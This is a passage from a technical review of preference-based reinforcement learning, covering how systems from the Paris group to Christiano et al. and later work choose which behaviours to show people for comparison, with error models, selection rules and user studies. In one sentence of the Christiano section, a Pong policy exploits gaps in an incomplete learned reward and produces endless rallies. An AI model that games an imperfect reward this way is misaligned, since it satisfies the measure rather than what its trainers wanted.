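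This argument works well for the 2014 experiments, where the program would have needed the same movement data with a known reward. It works less well for the maze, since Expert-Only reached the goal with far fewer robot runs. It also doesn't let anyone predict how many answers a new task will take, because that number depends on the features and movement data, which somebody would first have to choose and collect for the new robot.

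A proof of principle is also weaker support for the group's second claim, that the method still works when people answer inconsistently. Whether it does depends on what errors people make, and a simulation can test only the errors its designer has thought of. The docking robot did recover once from a real mistake, but to support this claim the group would have needed many more sessions with people who had not written the program.

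### Tests by another group

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested an approach that needs no model of the robot's movements. For each question, the robot makes ten runs with some randomness in its actions, and the user compares the run that has the highest learned utility with the best one so far. The program then updates the learned utility and improves the policy using all the movements it has recorded. It limits how much the policy can change at once so that the robot doesn't stop trying different actions too early.

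The simplest version fits w by linear programming. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, and the program maximizes the total margin by which the preferred runs win, counting double any pair that w puts in the wrong order. This took less than a tenth of a second. Two other versions drew samples from a probability distribution over w, which took 80 to 90 seconds in the grid.

They tested only one algorithm from the Paris series, the one from "Programming by Feedback", and only on the 25-square grid. They didn't test PPL, APRIL or the 2013 algorithms. They report that their own approach did better over 25 answers, but they show this as a curve and give no numbers. They describe the Paris algorithm's curve as the results that Akrour and colleagues obtained, and they thank Akrour for helping with the comparison, so the curve may show the original data rather than an independent rerun.

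Wirth and colleagues say their bicycle results are not directly comparable with the Paris group's. Their rides lasted 50 time steps, while the Paris group's lasted up to 30,000. Ten rides for each of 25 questions come to 12,500 steps, less than half of one full Paris demonstration, but staying up for 50 steps is a much easier test. The only pair of scores in their text, −211.3 against −385.2, comes from acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing itself up. The lower score belongs to an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz, so this comparison does not involve the Paris algorithms.

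They also learned utilities with 300 features on acrobot and 700 on a pendulum task, using 15 and 40 questions. They placed these features automatically, at states the robot had visited. Progress on the pendulum stalled for a while at a mediocre score, but the results suggest that a few dozen answers can be enough even without a short, hand-made description. However, the robot had to move more. If runs in the grid lasted 300 steps, as in the Paris version, 25 questions required 75,000 steps, compared with the 1,000 transitions that Akrour and colleagues recorded.

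Most importantly, Wirth and colleagues suggest that complex directed exploration may be unnecessary for choosing demonstrations, and that random variation is enough if the program controls how quickly the policy settles down. Their program never calculated what it would learn from an answer, yet it did better in the grid than one that maximized EUS. This is the closest anyone came to the comparison missing from the Paris papers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of EUS, because the two programs also fitted w and searched for policies differently. The simulated user made no mistakes, which favors a program that treats every answer as correct over one that allows for errors. Wirth and colleagues left noisy answers to later work.

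## 2015 to 2026: how later systems choose what to compare

The Paris programs scored behavior with a weighted sum of features, which a program can fit to a few answers if the features are good. Nobody has a good list of features for a typical video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that learns its own features, and paid contractors to compare behaviors. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as APRIL and "Programming by Feedback".

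### A reward from a neural network

The system runs three processes at the same time:

1. A simulated robot or game player practices, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the practice runs and shows a person two of them.
3. The program fits the reward network to all the answers so far.

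The network gives every time step a reward, and a clip's score is the sum of its rewards. The logistic model converts the difference between two clips' scores into the probability P that a person prefers the first clip to the second.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to 0.9·P + 0.05. Every answer then has a probability of at least 5%, so a single mistaken answer can't rule out the correct reward, as it could in the Paris group's 2013 error model. People could also call two clips equally good, which the program used, or say that they couldn't compare them, which it discarded. MAY had treated both answers alike.

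The program now picks from clips that the robot has already produced while practicing, instead of searching for a behavior to show. Akrour lists this among the main concessions that made the method work with deep networks. In 2014, a search for a high EUS could take nearly 100 policy optimizations per question. With a deep network, one optimization can take hours or days, and at five hours each, 100 would take about three weeks. Picking from stored clips takes almost no time, but the program can't show a behavior that the robot has never tried.

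### Three networks that disagree

To choose among the clips, the program fits three reward networks, each to a different random resample of the answers. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the ones on which the three predictions vary most. Suppose the networks give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. The variance is 0.107, so the pair is a good candidate. If all three predict 50%, the variance is zero, and the program skips the pair because all three networks rate the clips about equally good.

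This rule did not reliably help. When Christiano and colleagues tested it with simulated users who made no mistakes, it did worse than picking pairs at random on some tasks. They call it a crude approximation and say that a program should ideally choose questions by their expected value of information, citing APRIL, but they left that to later work. The 2017 system therefore shares the Paris group's loop but not its way of choosing demonstrations. It follows Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli in asking users to compare short clips.

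Spreading the questions across training mattered more. When all the questions came at the start, the network learned only part of the reward, and the policy exploited the gaps. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

### The contractor study

Contractors who didn't know the algorithm made the comparisons for six simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and an author made them for two more robot tasks. Each robot task took 700 comparisons and each game 5,500. At three to five seconds per comparison, people spent between 30 minutes and five hours on a task.

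On the robot tasks, the policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. With a four-legged robot, human answers led to better results than simulated ones, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the games, human answers often produced about the same results as 40% fewer simulated answers.

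In two games, the results depended heavily on what a person could see in a clip. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, and the trained player did better than one trained by a comparable algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, the player trained on human answers never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect this is because short clips of Qbert are confusing. Each of these human results comes from a single training run, so luck may explain some of the differences between tasks.

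Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. A reward for a backflip would be hard to write, so this task shows why comparisons are useful better than the standard tasks do. However, the researchers made these comparisons themselves.

### Are 500 answers too many?

In his 2024 talk, Akrour said that current deep methods need at least 500 answers, which he called unrealistic. He said that earlier methods that generated their own questions needed orders of magnitude fewer.

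The two groups differ much less in the human time they used than in the number of answers they collected. At three to five seconds each, 500 answers take 25 to 42 minutes. A full demonstration on the 2014 bicycle lasted several minutes, so 15 comparisons could take just as long. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Paris group but used less than ten times as much human time. They also worked on harder tasks, with robots that had dozens of degrees of freedom.

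"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) questions how much money a better way of choosing comparisons could save. It estimates that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for one game cost about $25, so even a perfect selection rule could have saved only part of the $36.

That calculation works when any contractor can answer the questions. Akrour objects that the study used answers from several people, which doesn't help if a system should learn what one particular person wants. His own application is advice for farmers, who differ in how they weigh yield against water and fertilizer. Each farmer has to answer the questions personally, so the number of answers needed matters more than it does for a video game.

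### Other ways to value a question

Other researchers kept the weighted sum and a probability distribution over w but replaced EUS. For a pair of runs, let P(q|w) be the probability that a user with weights w gives answer q, and let P(q) be the average of P(q|w) over every w that is still possible.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the question that should remove the most volume from the space of possible w. If users never err, answer q eliminates a share 1 − P(q) of the probability, so the expected amount is

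volume removal = Σ P(q)·(1 − P(q)) = 1 − Σ P(q)².

"Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions" (2017) proves a bound on the number of questions its method needs to ask a person to learn a reward function from their preferences. In a simulated driving task, the method learned faster than one that chose questions passively and one that didn't generate its own. The paper also reports a study with people.

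*Asking Easy Questions* instead maximizes information gain, the number of bits that the answer should reveal about w:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer given w)].

H is entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer, and the second is low when a user with known weights could choose easily.

The A, B, C example, with two equally likely types of user, shows how the rules differ. The last column uses the logistic model with γ = 5, and the other columns assume a user who makes no mistakes and picks at random between identical runs.

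| Pair shown | EUS | Volume removal | Information gain, no mistakes | Information gain, some mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.94 bits |
| C and A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.60 bits |
| C and C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives all three pairs the same value, including the useless one that shows C twice. It depends only on how unpredictable the answer is, and an answer can be unpredictable because the user is guessing. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that a pair of identical runs always achieves the highest possible volume removal. According to the paper, the rule works in practice only because the search usually stops at a local optimum before finding such a pair.

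If the user never makes mistakes, comparing A with B gives the same information gain as comparing C with A, because the answer to either comparison identifies the user's type. EUS is higher for A and B because the user also gets a better item. If the user can err, information gain is also higher for A and B, because their utilities differ by 1 for both types. The utilities of C and A differ by only 0.4 or 0.6, so the user is more likely to confuse them.

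Information gain avoids one weakness of EUS. In the earlier example of four equally likely tastes and a safe item, a question that narrowed the tastes down to two had no immediate value, although it made the next question decisive. The narrowing question has an information gain of one bit, compared with 0.81 bits for comparing a specialized item with the safe one. If the robot could demonstrate a suitable pair, a program that maximized information gain would therefore ask the narrowing question first and identify the user's taste after two questions.

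The weakness of information gain is that it also counts information that doesn't affect what the robot should do. Suppose one user ranks A, then B, then C, while another ranks A, then C, then B. Comparing B with C reveals which user is answering, which is worth a full bit, but the robot should do A either way.

*Asking Easy Questions* adds a rule for when to stop asking questions, a decision the Paris group's loop left to the user. Each question takes some of the user's time, and the program stops when even the best question wouldn't provide enough information to justify that time. The expected information from an answer can't grow as the program learns more, so a question that isn't worth asking now won't be worth asking later.

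### Showing the best run for two random guesses

Posterior sampling chooses comparisons without scoring questions. The program draws two values of w at random, according to their current probability, finds the best policy for each, and shows one run of each policy. While w is uncertain, the two draws tend to differ, so the program explores. As it learns more about w, the two policies converge.

In the A, B, C example, the program draws two different types half the time and shows A and B. Otherwise it shows A twice or B twice and learns nothing. It needs two questions on average to identify the user, while a program that maximizes EUS needs one. It never shows C, because C is not the best item for anyone. The search in "Programming by Feedback" also starts by drawing one w and finding its best policy, but then raises the EUS.

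Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into an algorithm that also learns how the robot's actions change its state. They cite APRIL and "Programming by Feedback" but did not test their method against either. They point out that several earlier algorithms ask fewer questions by running many simulations in between, which takes little effort. Their algorithm gives every robot run the same weight as an answer, so it would have reduced the number of robot runs, which the Paris counts left out.

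They proved that the program's policies converge on the best one with high probability, and that the total shortfall of the runs it shows grows only with the square root of time. As far as they knew, this was the first such guarantee for this kind of learning. But it describes the long run, so it doesn't support the claim that a few dozen comparisons are enough. With known movement rules, six states, two actions and runs of 50 steps, the bound improves on the obvious worst case only after about 5,000 comparisons.

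In three small simulated tasks, the method clearly outperformed an older preference-based method and was competitive with a program that saw the numerical rewards. On RiverSwim, most versions did best when the simulated user made a few mistakes, because mediocre policies were harder to escape with a perfectly reliable user. Akrour notes that solving two reinforcement-learning problems per question is hard with deep networks. A 2024 variant by Wu and colleagues halves the work by reusing the previous policy for one of the two runs.

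### When people judge a physical machine

The user study in *Asking Easy Questions* compared information gain with volume removal. Fifteen people judged the simulated car and tossing robot, and 12 judged a physical Fetch robot, a wheeled base with an arm, as it reached past obstacles. The Fetch group answered 30 questions each, giving 360 answers about a physical robot, compared with 25 in the 2013 docking trial.

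People found the information-gain questions easier, both in simulation and with the Fetch robot. On the two simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say that the two runs looked the same. At the end of those two tasks, they saw one behavior learned from each set of answers and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers skipped this step for the Fetch robot because the computation would have taken too long. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the comparison again with the same tasks and numbers of questions, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

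The study is good evidence against volume removal but weaker evidence that choosing questions carefully works better than asking random ones. Simulated users gave only slightly fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to random questions, and the people in the study never answered random questions.

A leg prosthesis is a more demanding test because only its wearer can feel whether it is comfortable and stable. Thatte, Duan and Geyer (2017), in *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer*, ask a person to walk with two settings in turn and say which was better. They cite Akrour and colleagues but object that such methods rely on simulators, which can't accurately predict how a person will walk with a prosthesis. They search the control settings directly, as Brochu and colleagues did with images. This is practical when a few fixed numbers define the controller.

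Their selection rule looks for information about which setting is best, and ignores the rest of the user's tastes:

1. The program draws 12 possible utility functions that fit the answers so far.
2. It finds the best setting under each of them.
3. It looks for a pair of settings whose comparison it can't predict now, but could predict if it knew the best setting.

A question that only distinguishes between two users with the same favorite has no value under this rule. The calculation takes about five seconds, so the wearer doesn't wait long.

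Thatte and colleagues compared their rule with expected improvement and with settings spread randomly but evenly over the range. Their rule did better in simulations with up to 100 questions, on random functions, feedback controllers and a walking model. In a pilot study with a powered prosthesis, it found good settings quickly and more consistently than the other two methods. Active rules have rarely been compared with random questions in tests with real users, as this one was.

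The result also bears on EUS, because choosing a demonstration by EUS with a fixed incumbent is a form of expected improvement. The comparison is less certain because the paper prints the formula for expected improvement with the signs for minimization, although better settings have higher values. If the program used that formula, it would have searched for bad settings. Brochu and colleagues printed the same signs in 2007, so a copied misprint is more likely.

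### Should questions come from the current policy?

By the early 2020s, several groups had found that, with deep networks, elaborate rules for selecting questions did little better than random selection. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. These rules are designed to improve the reward model for all behavior, so they often select questions about behavior that the robot no longer produces. If a robot is learning to grasp blocks, an answer about how to move around people may improve the model a lot without helping the robot grasp blocks.

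To fix this, the program keeps only the most recent runs, usually ten, and picks random pairs of clips from them. It uses one reward network because it doesn't need to measure disagreement between networks. When it updates the policy, it takes half of its practice data from these recent runs, where the reward model is most accurate.

Hu and colleagues tested this on six simulated walking and running tasks and three manipulation tasks. With the same number of answers, it did better than two leading methods that chose questions by disagreement. Those comparisons changed several things at once, but they also added the components one at a time and found that drawing questions from recent runs helped on its own. Taking 20% or 50% of the questions from older runs made the results worse.

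The explanation doesn't fit every case. Hu and colleagues say that methods that take clips from the current policy's runs don't have the problem. Christiano and colleagues used such a method, yet choosing clips by how much their networks disagreed still hurt some of their results. They used only three networks, so a better explanation may be that disagreement measured uncertainty poorly.

Akrour agrees that the reward model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, but calls the remedy pure exploitation, because two clips differ only through random variation in the policy. He asks whether people could rank such similar clips. The experiments didn't test this, because the clips were compared by a program that had access to the true reward and never made a mistake. The Paris group's 2013 error model suggests that people would often rank them incorrectly.

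Hu and colleagues cite the 2011 paper as an early example of learning from comparisons, but they don't cite the later Paris papers, where choosing demonstrations became the main subject. Their method resembles the 2016 method of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, which also relied on random variation around the current policy.

### Several unreliable trainers

The 2014 paper mentioned that several people might take turns answering, but its program didn't track who was reliable. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate each trainer's reliability while the robot learns. Their trainers call single actions right or wrong instead of comparing runs, and the robot also receives an ordinary reward. The 2025 paper doesn't cite the Paris papers.

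If a trainer is correct with probability C, each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is the best one by C/(1 − C). This factor is 9 when C = 0.9, 1.5 when C = 0.6, and 0.43 when C = 0.3, so the program counts a "right" from the third trainer as evidence against the action. A trainer who is usually wrong can therefore be more useful than one who is nearly guessing, as long as the program has an accurate estimate of C for each.

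Erskine and colleagues tested their program's estimates of C by comparing it with a program that always assumed C = 0.8, while the true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The fixed assumption worked slightly better when it was correct but did badly whenever it was too high. The program that estimated C did well throughout. The Paris grid study had not tested the case in which a program overestimates its user's reliability. But Erskine's program also receives the ordinary reward, which gives it independent evidence about which actions are good. A robot that learns only from comparisons would have to estimate its trainers' reliability from how well they agree with each other.

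The program asks about the actions whose quality is most uncertain. On a simulated diabetes task with four trainers of different reliability, it had to keep blood sugar within a healthy range:

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Random questions | Uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% of the time | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

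Most of the improvement came from having any feedback, and the choice of questions added five to eight percentage points. In a set of maze-like games, choosing questions made little difference on an open map but clearly helped where every successful route passed through a few narrow gates. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had similarly found that active choice helped most where random questions revealed little. All the trainers were simulated, with the same error rate for easy and difficult questions.

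Erskine and colleagues also describe two related methods from 2025. DUO combines Hu's idea with the older rules by choosing pairs of runs that are informative, varied and close to the current policy. Crowd-PrefRL combines comparisons from many people.

### Better uncertainty, or better questions?

Computing information gain requires samples of the utilities the user might have. The Paris group could draw such samples for 16 weights but had trouble with 25, and a neural network has thousands. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the network's weights vary in only 200 directions. It finds these directions by training the network briefly on eight answers and recording how the weights change.

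They use an extended Kalman filter, a method also used to track moving objects, within the 200 directions. It keeps a best estimate and a table of how uncertain that estimate is in each direction and how the errors relate. After each answer, it shifts the estimate in proportion to how much the answer differed from the prediction. The table has 40,000 entries, while one for the full network would have more than 16 million, since the connections between its two hidden layers alone number 4,096. The filter never refits old answers, so a full session took 12 minutes, compared with several hours for the two slowest alternatives.

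The filter also makes smaller updates when an answer contradicts a confident prediction, because changes in the network then have little effect on the predicted probability. Other things being equal, an answer that contradicts a 95% prediction moves the estimate only about a third as far as an answer to a question that looked like a toss-up. This limits the effect of mistaken answers, but it also slows correction when a confident prediction is wrong.

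Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks, with 60 further questions per run. Each method chose its questions either by information gain or at random. The simulated user gave the wrong answer 5% to 15% of the time. The table shows how much active choice improved the prediction of new answers over the whole session:

| How the program represents uncertainty | Gain from active choice | p-value |
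|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter in 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Switching off random parts of one network (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| A bell curve around the best network (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| A random walk over the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

With the Kalman filter, active questions raised the score by only 0.01 over random ones, which was not a significant difference. When both used active questions, the filter scored 0.05 higher than the five networks, so with random questions it would still have beaten the networks' active score by about 0.04. In this test, modeling uncertainty well raised the score more than choosing questions actively.

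The better reward models did not lead to better policies. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on each method's learned reward, and all performed about equally well, on par with or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. These policies learned entirely from recorded runs, some by experts, so a better reward model may have had little room to help. Using recorded runs also makes the 68 answers hard to compare with Akrour's figure of 500, because the robot didn't have to discover any behavior itself.

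When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods predicted those answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences in what people wanted, which a model of a single user can't represent. They cite the 2017 survey that Akrour co-wrote but none of the Paris papers from 2011 to 2014.

### EUS and the crop project

None of these later experiments tests EUS, so it is unknown how it compares with information gain or posterior sampling when the features and policy search are the same. In 2024, Akrour still presented EUS as a candidate for deep methods, alongside posterior sampling. The obstacle is that finding a policy with a high EUS means solving difficult reinforcement-learning problems between questions, which is also what led Christiano and colleagues to use stored clips.

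Akrour's project NeuRL tries to remove this obstacle in agriculture. Using a simulator of 42 crops, its program learns to decide when to plant and how much to water and fertilize. He expects 500 answers to be too many for this task. He plans to use networks that grow during training, which might keep them from forgetting what they have learned, and to reuse recorded transitions, as the Paris group did in 2014. The project hired an engineer in May 2024, and a doctoral student started that October. Akrour's 2026 paper with Driss and Davey, *PB²*, deals with users who make mistakes when two runs are similar, as the 2013 workshop papers did.
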